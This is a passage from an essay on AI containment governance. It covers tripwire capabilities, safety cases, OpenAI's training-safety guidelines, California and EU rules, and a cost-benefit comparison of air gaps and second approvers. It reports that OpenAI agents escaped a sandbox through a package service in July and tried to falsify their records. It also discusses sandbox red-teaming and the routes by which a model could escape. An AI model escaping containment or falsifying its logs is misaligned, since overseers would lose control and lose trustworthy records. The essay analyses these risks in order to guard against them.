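In practice, the burden of proof usually shifts to the developer when a model reaches a tripwire capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares developers' policies that set conditions for halting development or deployment when safeguards are inadequate for the risk. Once someone finds that a model has reached a dangerous level, the developer must halt unless it can show that its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, proposes shared standards of this kind, under which companies would have to demonstrate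 adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level.

This arrangement depends on measuring capability accurately. OpenAI wants to base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. If the measure understates what a model can do, the burden shifts to the developer too late. The proposal also doesn't settle who would enforce the levels, and a company that sets its own conditions for halting can rewrite them when they become expensive.

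OpenAI's internal monitoring has a much simpler rule. According to Help Net Security, when an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, so the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence. C is small because a pause loses only half an hour of computing, which makes the rule acceptable even though many pauses will turn out to have been unnecessary.

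### Safety cases

A safety case is the most developed way of putting the burden of proof on the developer. Anthropic uses AISI's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to both development and deployment, and says developers should be able to explain why they think each is safe enough.

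Dangerous industries have long used this idea. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began to require a safety case from the operator of every offshore installation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on this kind of experience to rethink the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed.

With a safety case, the sceptic's question changes sides. Critics no longer have to explain how the system would get out, because the developer has to explain why it wouldn't. The logic changes too. "It will escape" is a disjunctive claim, but "it will not escape" is conjunctive:

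not (A or B or C) = (not A) and (not B) and (not C)

If there are ten independent escape routes and the developer is 99% sure of having blocked each one, the chance that all ten are blocked is only about 90%. The developer's case for containment now has the problem that Carlsmith's critics saw in his argument, which also multiplied the probabilities of several stages.

The developer also has to address routes that nobody has listed. A barrier that works for any route, such as having no network connection, covers some of them. Searches for holes cover others, if the developer can show that the searchers would probably have found one. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That limit would be very useful because people could compare it with C / L, which they can't do with a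 document that only describes how many precautions the developer took.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

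The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that, for containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model they are training, and attack every service the model could touch. They should also store the agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The attacks would have covered the package service that OpenAI's agents escaped through in July, and the unalterable transcripts address the agents' attempts to falsify their records.

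*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜 on the same guidelines, describes who checks the argument. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report that the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a newly found vulnerability, undermines the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that relied on that case.

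That last rule would have mattered in July, when OpenAI restarted the tests within days of repairing the package service. Another rule automatically pauses a run if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. It probably would not have stopped the June run, because staff responded to the alert in that case.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, whether inside or outside the company. Everyone with a veto also works for a company that loses ground to its competitors when it stops. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi was unsure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out.

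Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, since it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. The dissenting report is a sensible defence against this, at least if its author can risk being unpopular, but outside reviewers are a better one. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk by a member of a developer's team, mentions a separate review that disputed some details and agreed that the risk was very low.

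OpenAI went further in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it commits to training its most advanced models with no live internet access, on clusters completely isolated by network barriers, while teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also concludes from the July break-in that nobody should rely on sandboxing alone. The planned isolation is close to the air gap in the example above, but the barriers are partly software and can have flaws of their own.

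### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to ask for arguments of this kind. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, including risks that could arise from a model evading its developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to explain in writing why they consider the remaining risk acceptable.

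OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets both sets of rules. In it, OpenAI says that its risk assessments cover models it has released and, in some cases, models it only uses internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The assessments of internal models matter most for containment, since the July break-in began in an internal test.

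These rules leave the choice of container largely to the developer. That is defensible while nobody knows which design works best, since a law requiring one type of sandbox could be out of date within a year. But regulators then have to be able to judge whether a developer's argument is sound, which takes more expertise than checking whether a computer is disconnected from the network.

### Choosing the precaution

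Deciding to take some precaution requires much less mechanistic detail than choosing which one. Suppose a laboratory puts the chance of an escape at 5% and the loss at $20 million. The expected loss is $1 million, so the laboratory should be willing to spend something on precautions even if it has no idea how the escape would happen.

Now suppose it has two options. An air gap costs $200,000 and stops 90% of escapes through the network. Requiring a second person to approve every release costs $150,000 in staff time and stops half the escapes in which the system persuades somebody to let it out. These figures are invented. The total risk is 5% in both right-hand columns.

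| Precaution | Cost | Saving if the risk is 4% network, 1% persuasion | Saving if the risk is 1% network, 4% persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | $200,000 | $720,000 | $180,000 |
| Second approver | $150,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

In the first case the laboratory should pay for only the air gap, and in the second for only the second approver. Two managers who agree on how likely an escape is can therefore disagree about what to do, and "it would get out somehow" doesn't help them settle it. They need only a rough estimate of how the risk divides between types of route, not the exact steps of an escape.

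A laboratory that can't say even this much has to use measures that work against every route, such as a pause or a much less useful system. These tend to be the most expensive measures, and a high C needs a high probability to justify it. Dubber and Lazar's complaint about missing guidance therefore matters to defenders of the escape claim as well as to engineers. A defender who can name the likely types of route can ask for cheaper precautions, and only has to convince people of a much lower probability to get them.
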